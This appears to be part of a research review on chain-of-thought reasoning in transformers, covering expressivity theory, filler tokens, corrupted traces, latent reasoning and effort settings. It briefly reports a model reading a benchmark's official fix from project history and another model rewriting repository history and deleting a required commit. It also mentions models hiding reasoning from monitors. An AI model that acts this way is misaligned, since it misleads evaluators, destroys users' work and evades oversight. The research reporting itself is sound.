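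A model that answers immediately has to follow all six swaps in one pass. In a transformer, each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, using the layer below's vectors for that token and, through an operation called attention, for earlier tokens. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a network with 60 layers can do at most 60 of these computations in a row. Writing a token extends this sequence because the top layer's result is turned into text, which becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. With L layers and T written tokens, the longest chain of dependent computations is about L × T layers instead of L.

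The ball problem also has a shortcut. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes three rounds for six swaps, ten for about a thousand and twenty for about a million, so a deep network could, in principle, handle a very long list in a single pass. But longer lists need more rounds, and a given network has a fixed number of layers, so with this method some lists will always be too long for it to handle in a single pass.

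### What transformers can compute with and without a trace

Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with the length of the input, n. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a trace place the problems they can solve in a class called TC⁰. These problems can be solved by circuits of fixed depth, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates. The number of gates grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of n. Such circuits can do much work in parallel, but only a fixed number of steps in a row.

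In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from a trace of a given length.

| Length of the trace | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| No trace | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
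| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm solves in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states, such as the five possible positions of the ball. The table follows from a more general result. Write CoT(t) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens, and TIME(t) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Then

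TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the right-hand side ignores logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The right half limits the benefit of a trace, since a Turing machine can do the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps.

These results assume that the network's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The left half also requires an idealised form of attention, in which each token attends equally to a chosen set of earlier tokens but not to itself, and a slightly modified form of the normalisation that transformers apply between layers. The right half holds with or without these changes. The claim that a linear trace adds power depends on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹.

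Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached similar conclusions for networks that round every number to a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without a trace, such networks can't tell whether a sufficiently long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. With T intermediate tokens, they can reproduce any circuit with T gates. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. Attention fetches the two earlier results that the gate needs, and the network combines them to produce the token. The construction lets the network's vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length and allows a different network for each input length.

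Li and colleagues' main example is close to the cup problem. Given a list of rearrangements of five items, the task is to decide whether together they restore the original order. A transformer can solve it with a trace as long as the list. If the conjecture about TC⁰ and NC¹ is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it for lists of every length without a trace. With only three or four items, circuits of fixed depth can solve the problem.

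A very short trace adds little to what a model can compute. If a model writes ten tokens that can each be only 0 or 1, there are just 1,024 possible traces. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would have written. In general, a trace whose length is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, has only polynomially many possible versions, so a shallow circuit can always check them all. Reasoning models usually write far more than that, often thousands of tokens about a problem stated in a few hundred.

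These theorems support the budget reading in one respect. For a network of fixed depth, some problems require a certain number of sequential steps, however skilled the model is. Adding layers helps much less than adding tokens, because doubling the number of layers only doubles the chain of computation, while writing 100 tokens makes it about 100 times longer. But CoT(t) contains whatever some transformer can solve with t tokens, so the theorems don't show that a particular model will use those tokens well, or that training will find the right parameters.

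Li and colleagues tested what small transformers learn from training on four kinds of problem. One group was trained to give only the answer. A second was trained to write the intermediate results and read them back. A third, called "hint", was trained to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't use them as input for later steps. This third group controls for the fact that written steps also give a model more to learn from.

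Models without a reasoning trace mostly scored about 20% on the rearrangements of five items, no better than guessing one of five positions. Models that could read back their own steps solved the task even with few layers. They also had a large advantage on two other problems that seem to require sequential work. Shallow "hint" models did well on addition with remainders, which a network can do in parallel, for lists of reasonable length. This is strong evidence that reading earlier results back in itself helps, at least in small networks trained on a single task.

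### Extra tokens without content

Dots give a model extra passes but don't record the results. Reading a dot therefore gives the model no new information, and the chain of dependent computations stays L layers long, however many dots there are. Li and colleagues use this to explain why dots brought no improvement in an early experiment by Wei and colleagues.

Dots can still let the network do more calculations in parallel, though not more steps one after another. Each dot has its own vector in every layer, which can hold part of the calculation, and the final token can use all these vectors.

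*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a problem that suits this kind of work, called 3SUM. The input is a list of digit groups, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the inputs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 and so do the second digits. The model can use each dot to add one pair of inputs, independently of the other pairs, and the next layer can then check whether a third input completes the sum.

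The researchers trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on lists of three-digit groups. With six groups, it could learn the task with or without dots. With twelve, it scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to chance, without them, even though the version without dots had five times as many passes through the training data.

The model learned to use dots only with special training data, which included written solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs and so divided the work into parallel parts. When the researchers trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of fourteen groups, the same as without dots. They also tried written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning. In eight of nine runs, the model didn't transfer what it had learned to the dots.

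Pfau and colleagues noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models from 2023 or earlier, gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Some later models do gain. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet) between a question and its answer. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models that hadn't had reinforcement learning for reasoning. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

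| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Give the last letter of a name that the model has to recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

An example of the last task is to find 3y − 79 if x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. This takes four operations in a row (102, 81, 243, 164), which can fit within the dozens of layers of a large network. Filler nearly doubled accuracy, but it didn't have to extend the chain to do so, only to give the network more room to carry it out.

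Brauer and colleagues found direct evidence for this by translating the vectors inside DeepSeek V3 into the tokens they most resembled. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in successive layers at the position of the answer. With filler, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the filler dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The filler calculation therefore looked like one ordinary pass spread over more positions rather than silent step-by-step reasoning.

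The researchers also tested whether the model used these values. They took 409 pairs of equation problems that differed in an intermediate value and copied the model's stored activity at the dots from one problem to the other. This changed the answer 35% of the time, so the dots did contribute to it. But the changed answer was usually wrong for both problems, and the model gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases.

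Filler is the clearest case of extra computation helping without useful words, so it supports the budget reading for problems that fit within the network's depth. But models differ in how much they gain from it. With filler, Qwen 3 (480 billion parameters) improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and not at all on addition. DeepSeek V3 also gained more from counting in order than from the same symbols in scrambled order. Apparently, only some models learn in training to use spare computation, as the capability reading would suggest.

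### Traces copied from other problems

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University trained models on intermediate steps with the wrong content, instead of removing the content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the normal training data, each maze came with a record of how the standard search algorithm A* had explored it, followed by the correct route. In the "swapped" data, the route was still correct, but the record came from a different maze.

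On new mazes of the same type, a model trained only on routes solved 10.0%. The model trained on normal traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%, although it never wrote a valid record of a search through the maze it was solving. A second pair of models was trained on cave-like mazes. On mazes of an unfamiliar type, the swapped version solved 95.4% and the normal version solved 62.1%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy further without making the traces more reliable. For the normal model trained on cave-like mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

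Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the traces isn't the main reason they help. That is hard to dispute for the models trained on swapped traces, but what helped them instead is less clear. A swapped trace gives the model extra tokens to compute with, as a row of dots would. It is also a correct record of a search in another maze, so training on it may teach the model which cells are neighbours and how a search proceeds. Training another model on equally long rows of dots would help separate these effects.

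Intermediate steps may also matter less in mazes than in most other problems. The answer is a list of moves, and each move the model writes records how far it has got. The answer itself therefore works partly as a trace, which an answer consisting of a single number could not do.

The same group later tested this kind of problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems in which software can check every step. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and ask for the total number of organs. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. In some training sets they replaced the traces with those of unrelated problems, and in others they shuffled tokens within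 the traces.

| Traces used in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

The 81.7% average for swapped traces comes mostly from short problems and understates the harm on long ones. The model correctly answered almost every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. Always answering zero would score about 15%. The theory predicts roughly this pattern. A network can solve a short chain of calculations in a single pass, so the trace's content doesn't matter. A longer chain requires recorded results, which a trace about another problem doesn't contain.

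The results from the swapped models therefore support the budget reading on short problems, but they are strong evidence against its crude version on long ones, where the same number of tokens without the right content barely helped. They also limit what we can conclude from the mazes. If Puduppully and colleagues had reported only the average, their experiment would have seemed to confirm that content hardly matters.

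The results with shuffled traces are harder to interpret. No trace from the 10% model passed the automatic check, yet its accuracy was the same as with correct traces, probably because most of each trace was in place and the model could still find the intermediate results it needed. With more shuffling, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further on longer problems. This shows that the arrangement of the symbols matters, since shuffled and correct traces contain the same ones. But shuffling also makes it harder to tell which number belongs to which quantity, so this isn't a clean test of whether the logic of the steps matters once the intermediate results are recorded.

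An invalid trace can also contain all the right numbers. If two quantities both equal 21 and the model names the wrong one in a sum, the trace fails the check even though the arithmetic is the same. Even for the model trained on correct traces, 31.6% of right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid traces. The maze checker also rejects a whole trace for a single wrong operation. If a model got each operation right 99.9% of the time, only 45% of its 800-operation traces would pass.

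### Information for the model and meaning for the reader

Much of the disagreement about content arises because the word can refer either to what the tokens mean in English or to the information they carry for the model. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a calculation from one pass to the next, and that people shouldn't interpret them by their English meaning. In the cup problem, the trace has to distinguish five positions, but any five symbols would do. A model could write "apple" for position 4 and "therefore" for position 5 and still track the ball. The trace would make no sense to a reader, but the model would still need those words to get the answer, because a row of identical dots wouldn't record the ball's position.

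A trace can be unreadable and still be essential to the model. Experiments on the content of traces can therefore support only a narrower version of the capability reading. They can show that a model has to record and use intermediate results, but not that it reasons in the way its sentences suggest.

The content of the traces a model learns from is a separate question. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to GSM8K problems, some with errors introduced. They counted an answer as correct if either of two attempts was right. The model's accuracy was 43.6% after training on correct solutions and averaged 13.8% when every solution contained errors. Reinforcement learning then raised both versions to about 60%, but it reached only 35.0% when the model had not been trained to imitate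 solutions first.

Eight short examples were enough to make the difference, each containing one addition problem with a wrong answer, such as 655 + 115 = 26, laid out like a reasoning trace. A model trained to imitate these examples and then trained with reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, compared with 60.9% when the eight sums were correct. Wrong sums have no obvious advantage over correct ones, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

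Misra and colleagues infer that imitation teaches the form of a trace and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens abilities a base model already has, since eight wrong sums can't have taught the model to solve word problems. But reinforcement learning rewarded right answers throughout, so the model could have replaced the bad steps with good ones. The result shows that a model can recover from bad examples, but it doesn't show that a model can reach the right answer through bad steps.

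### Cutting a trace and watching the answer

A more direct test is to change the trace a model has just written and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they replaced some of a base model's tokens. The replacements raised the model's accuracy but also made its traces longer.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces short instead. They stop a trace after k of its T tokens, make the model answer at once, and measure the probability p_k that it gives to the answer it reached with the full trace. The probability with the full trace is p_T. Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

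CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cutting point from 1 to T. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer is already as probable at the beginning of the trace as at the end, CIR is zero.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can get the answer from the trace without seeing the question. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A low score is more informative than a high one, because it means the trace is too vague to identify an answer without the question. A trace can easily score 1 even if it leaves out steps, as long as it still points to the answer.

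Yu and colleagues applied both measures to a three-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR on each of 40 tasks, including puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers read a CIR near zero as a sign that the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the trace. But CIR averages over the whole trace, so it can also be near zero when the model needed only the early steps to reach its answer. Suppose the final answer has a probability of 10% for the first half of a trace and 90% from then on. With natural logarithms, CIR is about 0.18. If the same jump comes after only a tenth of the trace, CIR is about 0.04. A trace that finds the answer early and then checks it at length would therefore seem unimportant.

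A second experiment supports the researchers' explanation for many of the tasks. They trained the model again, this time to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, final accuracy averaged about 5 points lower when the model was trained with traces than without them. On the other tasks, where the traces mattered more by these measures, training with them gave an accuracy 18 points higher.

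That distinction also helps explain other conflicting results. Brauer and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when a task requires a chain of thought. But in the experiments where models followed hints without mentioning them, a model could adopt the suggested answer without working anything out, so those experiments are a poor guide to how models behave on problems that need many steps.

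On some tasks, however, the traces were useless because the model hadn't learned to write good ones. Yu and colleagues studied eight tasks with CIR and SR close to zero, including small sudoku puzzles and rotating a grid of numbers. Before RLVR, they trained the model on up to 512 reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. With the larger sets of traces, accuracy after RLVR reached roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without them. CIR rose from about 0.05 to 0.4, and SR from below 0.1 to as much as 0.75.

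This is some of the best evidence here for the capability reading. The model could write a trace in both cases, but the trace helped much more after the model learned what to put in it. The experiment doesn't hold length constant, though, and the researchers found that CIR and SR tend to rise as traces get longer, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

The researchers also added CIR or SR to the reward during RLVR, and both measures rose while accuracy stayed about the same. A trace can thus become easier to check, and the model's answer can depend more on it, without the model solving more problems.

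### Reasoning without words

If a trace helps because it carries results from one pass to the next, those results don't have to be words. Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, run their internal vectors through the same block of layers several times before choosing a token. Other designs feed the top layer's vector back into the bottom layer as the next input, instead of a written token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats this internal computation as an alternative to a written trace.

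Loops add sequential steps, which dots do not. Sending the vectors 50 times through a block of 10 layers gives 500 layer computations in sequence. In the cup problem, the model could use each loop to track one more swap or to combine swaps in pairs, as in the shortcut, and it would write only the final position.

A vector can also hold far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. However, a written "4" is exactly 4, while small errors in a vector can build up over many loops.

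Small experiments suggest that models can store the same intermediate results as text or in special tokens that don't correspond to words. Brauer and colleagues describe one by Zhu and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on artificial tasks. The model used its written intermediate results to reach the answer, and could also learn to store them in the special tokens. Goyal and colleagues added meaningless "pause" tokens during pretraining and found gains on several benchmarks, but the results were mixed when they introduced the tokens only in later training. Pause tokens are more like filler dots than loops, so those gains don't show that the model was doing more steps in a row.

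Models that reason in vectors would fit the budget reading well in one way, since they use no words and the number of loops directly measures computation. But they would still have to learn what to store in the vectors and how to use it, which is the part of reasoning the capability reading emphasises. They would show that this ability doesn't depend on putting thoughts into sentences.

Researchers can sometimes recover reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Brauer and colleagues decoded DeepSeek V3's and Kimi K2's vectors at the filler tokens, had another language model interpret the results, and recovered the intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. They chose tasks with one or two clear intermediate values, and long calculations could be much harder to decode. Researchers would also need to measure the compute budget in a unit other than tokens, because two looped models could write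 the same number of tokens after very different amounts of computation.

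## Can models judge how much thinking a problem needs?

The compute a system uses on one problem isn't available for the next. A user or developer can limit how long a model reasons, or the model can stop when further thinking no longer seems worthwhile. Stopping at the right time takes judgement, which may be a cognitive skill in its own right.

### When another step is worth its cost

Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), as Fan and colleagues summarise it, treats computation as a decision and uses its expected value to choose which operations to perform. A system following this rule keeps computing as long as the expected improvement to its decision outweighs the resources that further computation would use.

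Suppose a model faces two questions worth 100 points each, and every 1,000 tokens of thinking cost the equivalent of 8 points. The table gives its chance of answering each question correctly. (Without any thinking, the chance is zero.)

| Tokens spent | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 92% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 93% | 65% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 70% |

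On question A, the second thousand tokens add 10 points, more than the 8 needed to justify using them, but the third thousand add only 2, so the model should stop at 2,000. On question B, it should stop at 4,000, because the fifth thousand add only 5 points. The expected total is then 155 points from 6,000 tokens. Splitting the same tokens evenly would give 147 points, and using 4,000 on A and 2,000 on B would give 123.

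A model that looks only one step ahead can stop reasoning too soon. The first thousand tokens on question B add 5 points but incur a penalty of 8, so the model would stop immediately and miss the much larger gains that follow.

The right amount of thinking also depends on a question's value, but isn't proportional to it. If B were worth only 33 points, no amount of thinking would justify the tokens used, and the model should skip it. If A were worth 300 points, the model should still stop at 2,000 tokens, because the third thousand would add only 6 points.

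A real model doesn't have such a table. It has to use the wording of the question or its progress so far to estimate the gains, and estimating also uses tokens.

### How developers produce effort settings

An effort setting lets the user influence this trade-off, but developers implement it in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. The keyword changes how long the model tends to think but doesn't set a fixed amount. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports that on a test of social bias, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort, with a median of zero, and 86 tokens at medium effort.

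Alibaba's software can limit Qwen3's thinking by cutting the trace short, as in budget forcing. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) used this method with limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows scores rising smoothly with the limit, but Wu found that stopping a model before it has finished can produce such a curve by itself. Cutting the trace short requires no judgement from the model, whereas Qwen3's switch between thinking and answering directly depends on training. The technical report notes that the model still sometimes used the wrong mode after learning both.

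DeepSeek instead trained its models with length penalties. In its simplest form, the reward for an attempt becomes

reward = correctness − λ · (number of tokens),

where λ is the penalty per token. Under this reward, the best length for a problem is the one at which another token adds as much expected accuracy as it costs. The penalty therefore plays the same role as the 8 points in the example, and higher effort corresponds to a lower price for thinking.

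According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained specialist models with a different length penalty and maximum text length for each effort mode, then distilled specialists into the final model. In the highest mode, the software also adds an instruction to the prompt. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a numerical effort value, where lower values had a stronger penalty during training.

Sun and colleagues describe how the developers of Kimi K3, an open model from China, penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget set for each problem. The budget includes the text the model writes when calling tools. This penalty discourages very long attempts, but it gives the model no reason to save tokens once it is under budget.

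An effort setting therefore depends on what the model has learned about stopping, except when software cuts off the reasoning. Some models haven't learned to stop reliably. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that sometimes never ended their thinking phase. Without a limit, they filled the available space with reasoning and scored close to zero. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably, and the report says the small ones probably lacked reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

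A model may reason even with thinking switched off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models from several companies still wrote out inferences in their visible answers. That could help explain an odd result from Sun and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on the 2026 AIME with thinking disabled and 72.3% at low effort. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance, but the model evidently solved most of the problems without a separate thinking phase.

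### What extra effort buys

In the two-question example, lowering the penalty for thinking from 8 points to 3 would leave the best amount of thinking for question A at 2,000 tokens but raise it to 5,000 for question B. A model that judged difficulty well would likewise use most of its extra effort on hard tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on AIME, GPQA Diamond, SWE-Bench Pro (bugs and feature requests from real software projects) and Terminal-Bench (tasks carried out through a computer's command line). On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose 2.5 times on Terminal-Bench and 4.5 times on SWE-Bench Pro, from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. About half of the SWE-Bench Pro increase came from rereading the task's growing history with each call, as the model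 made almost twice as many calls.

These figures show that models use more compute even on tasks that don't strictly require it, but the figures overstate the waste. On AIME, a problem counted as solved at low effort if one attempt in ten succeeded. Extra thinking on such a problem may make success far more reliable. A model also can't predict with certainty that its first answer will pass, so some checking is reasonable even when it turns out to be unnecessary.

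Counting the user's waiting time at the average American hourly wage would raise the $1.24 cost to $4.62, assuming the user does nothing else meanwhile. The best amount of thinking therefore depends partly on who is waiting, which the model can't determine from the task alone.

Higher effort usually raised overall accuracy, but models failed some tasks they had solved at a lower setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, the highest setting in the study. At extra-high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high.

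This is very weak evidence that more thinking did harm. Each model tried each task once per setting, and a model that succeeds half the time on a task will often pass in one run and fail in the next. If each of the 13 changed results were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues also analysed four runs per task on another benchmark and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. They therefore don't claim that higher effort made success less likely on particular tasks.

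There is better evidence that effort changes how a model works. In SWE-Bench Pro, a project's history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort, and its success rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it solved 59.1% of tasks at both settings.

Much of this model's apparent benefit from thinking longer therefore probably came from finding an existing answer. The sample had only 44 tasks, so the two equal scores don't show that effort had no effect. In the restricted version, Kimi K3 still improved from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at maximum effort.

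Models also checked their work more at higher effort, but a check helps only if it tests the right thing. When GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software repository, it checked its work more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit, or saved version, that had to remain. It passed the task at a lower effort setting.

### Choosing in advance and reacting along the way

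Sun and colleagues showed models each task and asked them to choose the lowest effort setting at which they could still solve it. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

A simple outside rule worked better: each task started at the lowest effort, with a retry at the highest only if an external check found the first attempt wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 88.6%, from 83.0% when it always used extra-high effort, and lowered its cost by 17.4%.

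The improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the rule chooses effort well, because the rule gets a second attempt and a reliable judge. The researchers calculated its score from runs they had already made, so it solved every task that either setting had solved and could not have scored lower than the highest setting alone. In a fairer comparison on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, every policy could retry after a failure.

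| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra-high | Extra-high, then extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |

Starting at low effort saved money but solved fewer tasks than two attempts at extra-high effort. The table also shows how much effort can matter. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, solved almost none of the 113 tasks with two low-effort attempts and only five with four.

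Models are bad at choosing effort in advance, but they respond to difficulty once they have started. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that token counts tended to rise with human response times, at both low and high effort. On the third of items that people found hardest, gpt-oss-20b answered 69.2% correctly at high effort and 53.8% at low effort, but on the easiest third the extra effort brought no clear benefit.

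A model can write more on a hard problem because it hasn't found an answer yet. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that gpt-oss models used more tokens on questions they eventually got wrong. The models may have kept trying too long, or hard questions may just take longer and more often end in failure. Judging effort well also means recognising when to give up, but tests that pose one question at a time rarely reward this.

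### One budget for a whole exam

Fan and colleagues built shared-budget exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. The model saw all the questions and their point values, and could answer in any order or skip some. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4.

The table shows how the number of tokens spent on a question correlated with its position in the exam, its difficulty and its value. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no consistent relationship.

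| Tokens spent compared with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models worked through the questions roughly in the order given, so they often ran out of tokens before the end. On 20-question exams, the open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions. The link between effort and difficulty weakened as the budget became tighter. Fan and colleagues infer that the models keep working on a hard question once they have started it, but don't set tokens aside for it beforehand.

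The low correlation with point value is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it looks. In the example above, tripling the value of question A didn't change how long the model should think about it. The model should weigh the points a question is likely to yield against the tokens it takes.

Fan and colleagues estimated how many points per token each question offered by giving it to the model separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided the question's points by the tokens used, or counted it as zero if the answer was wrong. On one set of 10-question exams, they compared the questions each model had worked on with the same number of questions that offered the most points per token. The overlap was 59%, exactly what chance would produce. The overlap with the earliest questions in the exam was 76%. About a third of the tokens used in the exams went to questions that the model had answered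 wrong when given each one separately.

The models couldn't have known exactly how much thinking each question needed, but even a rough sense of which questions needed little thinking and were worth many points should have helped them do better than chance. Asking them to plan how to divide their thinking didn't help them find those questions. On 20-question exams, it led the open models to work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%, but their effort followed point value even less closely than before.

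The two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when hard questions worth the fewest points came first than when easy, valuable questions did. Qwen3-32B, however, tended to work on the later questions first when the hard ones came at the beginning, and its score didn't fall. The paper's conclusion that models fail to adapt is therefore too broad, although Qwen3-32B showed no similar skill under the other scoring schemes.

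On 20-question exams, all seven models scored higher when each question came in a separate prompt with an equal share of the compute budget than when they divided the budget themselves. The average difference was 5 points. On five-question exams, the models' own allocation was slightly better. Separate prompts also prevent other questions from distracting the model, so allocation may explain only part of the difference on the 20-question exams.

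The test was also harder than a school exam in one respect. The prompt gave the total token budget but no running count of tokens used, so a model had to estimate how much was left. A student without a clock might also spend too long on the first few questions.

### Redundant text and unnecessary effort

Most companies hide or summarise their models' reasoning traces, which makes it hard to see how the extra tokens are used. Kimi K3's full traces are visible. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to mark text, such as repeated plans or facts, that could be cut without losing useful work.

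The researchers then deleted repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning while it worked. After each deletion, the model wrote its next action using only the remaining text.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | MCP-Atlas, tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs, and MCP-Atlas of tasks that need many different tools. The model could evidently act about as well after the software removed almost half of its written reasoning. But writing that text may still have helped. Repeating a fact, for example, may have helped the model produce the useful sentence that came next, and that sentence would remain after the deletion. The experiment therefore shows that the model didn't need the marked text once it was written, but not that it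 could have done without writing it.

Zeng and colleagues found that most of the extra reasoning at high effort was useful. At maximum effort, Kimi K3 wrote 6.6 times as many reasoning tokens as at low effort, and the judge rated 66% of the reasoning useful. The share of waste was usually highest near the start of a task, so cutting the trace short would often remove the more useful reasoning.

Even so, much of the extra effort didn't change the results. Raising effort from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but raising it from high to maximum didn't measurably improve it. In that last step, 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change, and 12% to failures that became successes. A trace can therefore contain few redundant sentences and still take more steps than the task needs.

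Maximum effort can be worthwhile on other tasks. On Argo-Bench, Kimi K3 gained another 5.8 points between high and maximum effort. Choosing a setting therefore requires knowing the kind of task, and the models in Sun and colleagues' test were no better than chance at using that kind of information.

### Training better allocation

A separate program can learn to allocate compute instead. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, let a language model make 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts at a question and take a vote. For each question x, the ideal number of attempts b is the one that maximises

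Acc(x, b) − λ · C(b),

where Acc is the chance that the vote is right, C is the cost and λ is again the price of compute. To fit a fixed budget, the researchers raise λ until the average cost over all questions is low enough. They prove that the cost never rises as λ goes up, so a simple search finds the right price.

The best allocation gave one attempt each to easy questions and to questions the model almost never solved. Most of the extra attempts went to questions of medium difficulty, where a vote could change the result.

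Computing this allocation requires many attempts at every question (48 in the experiments), which would defeat its purpose in normal use. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier to predict the best number of attempts from features such as the length of the question. With DeepSeek-V3 on the MATH benchmark and a limit of two attempts per question on average, the classifier's allocation reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for two attempts at every question and 57.1% for the ideal allocation.

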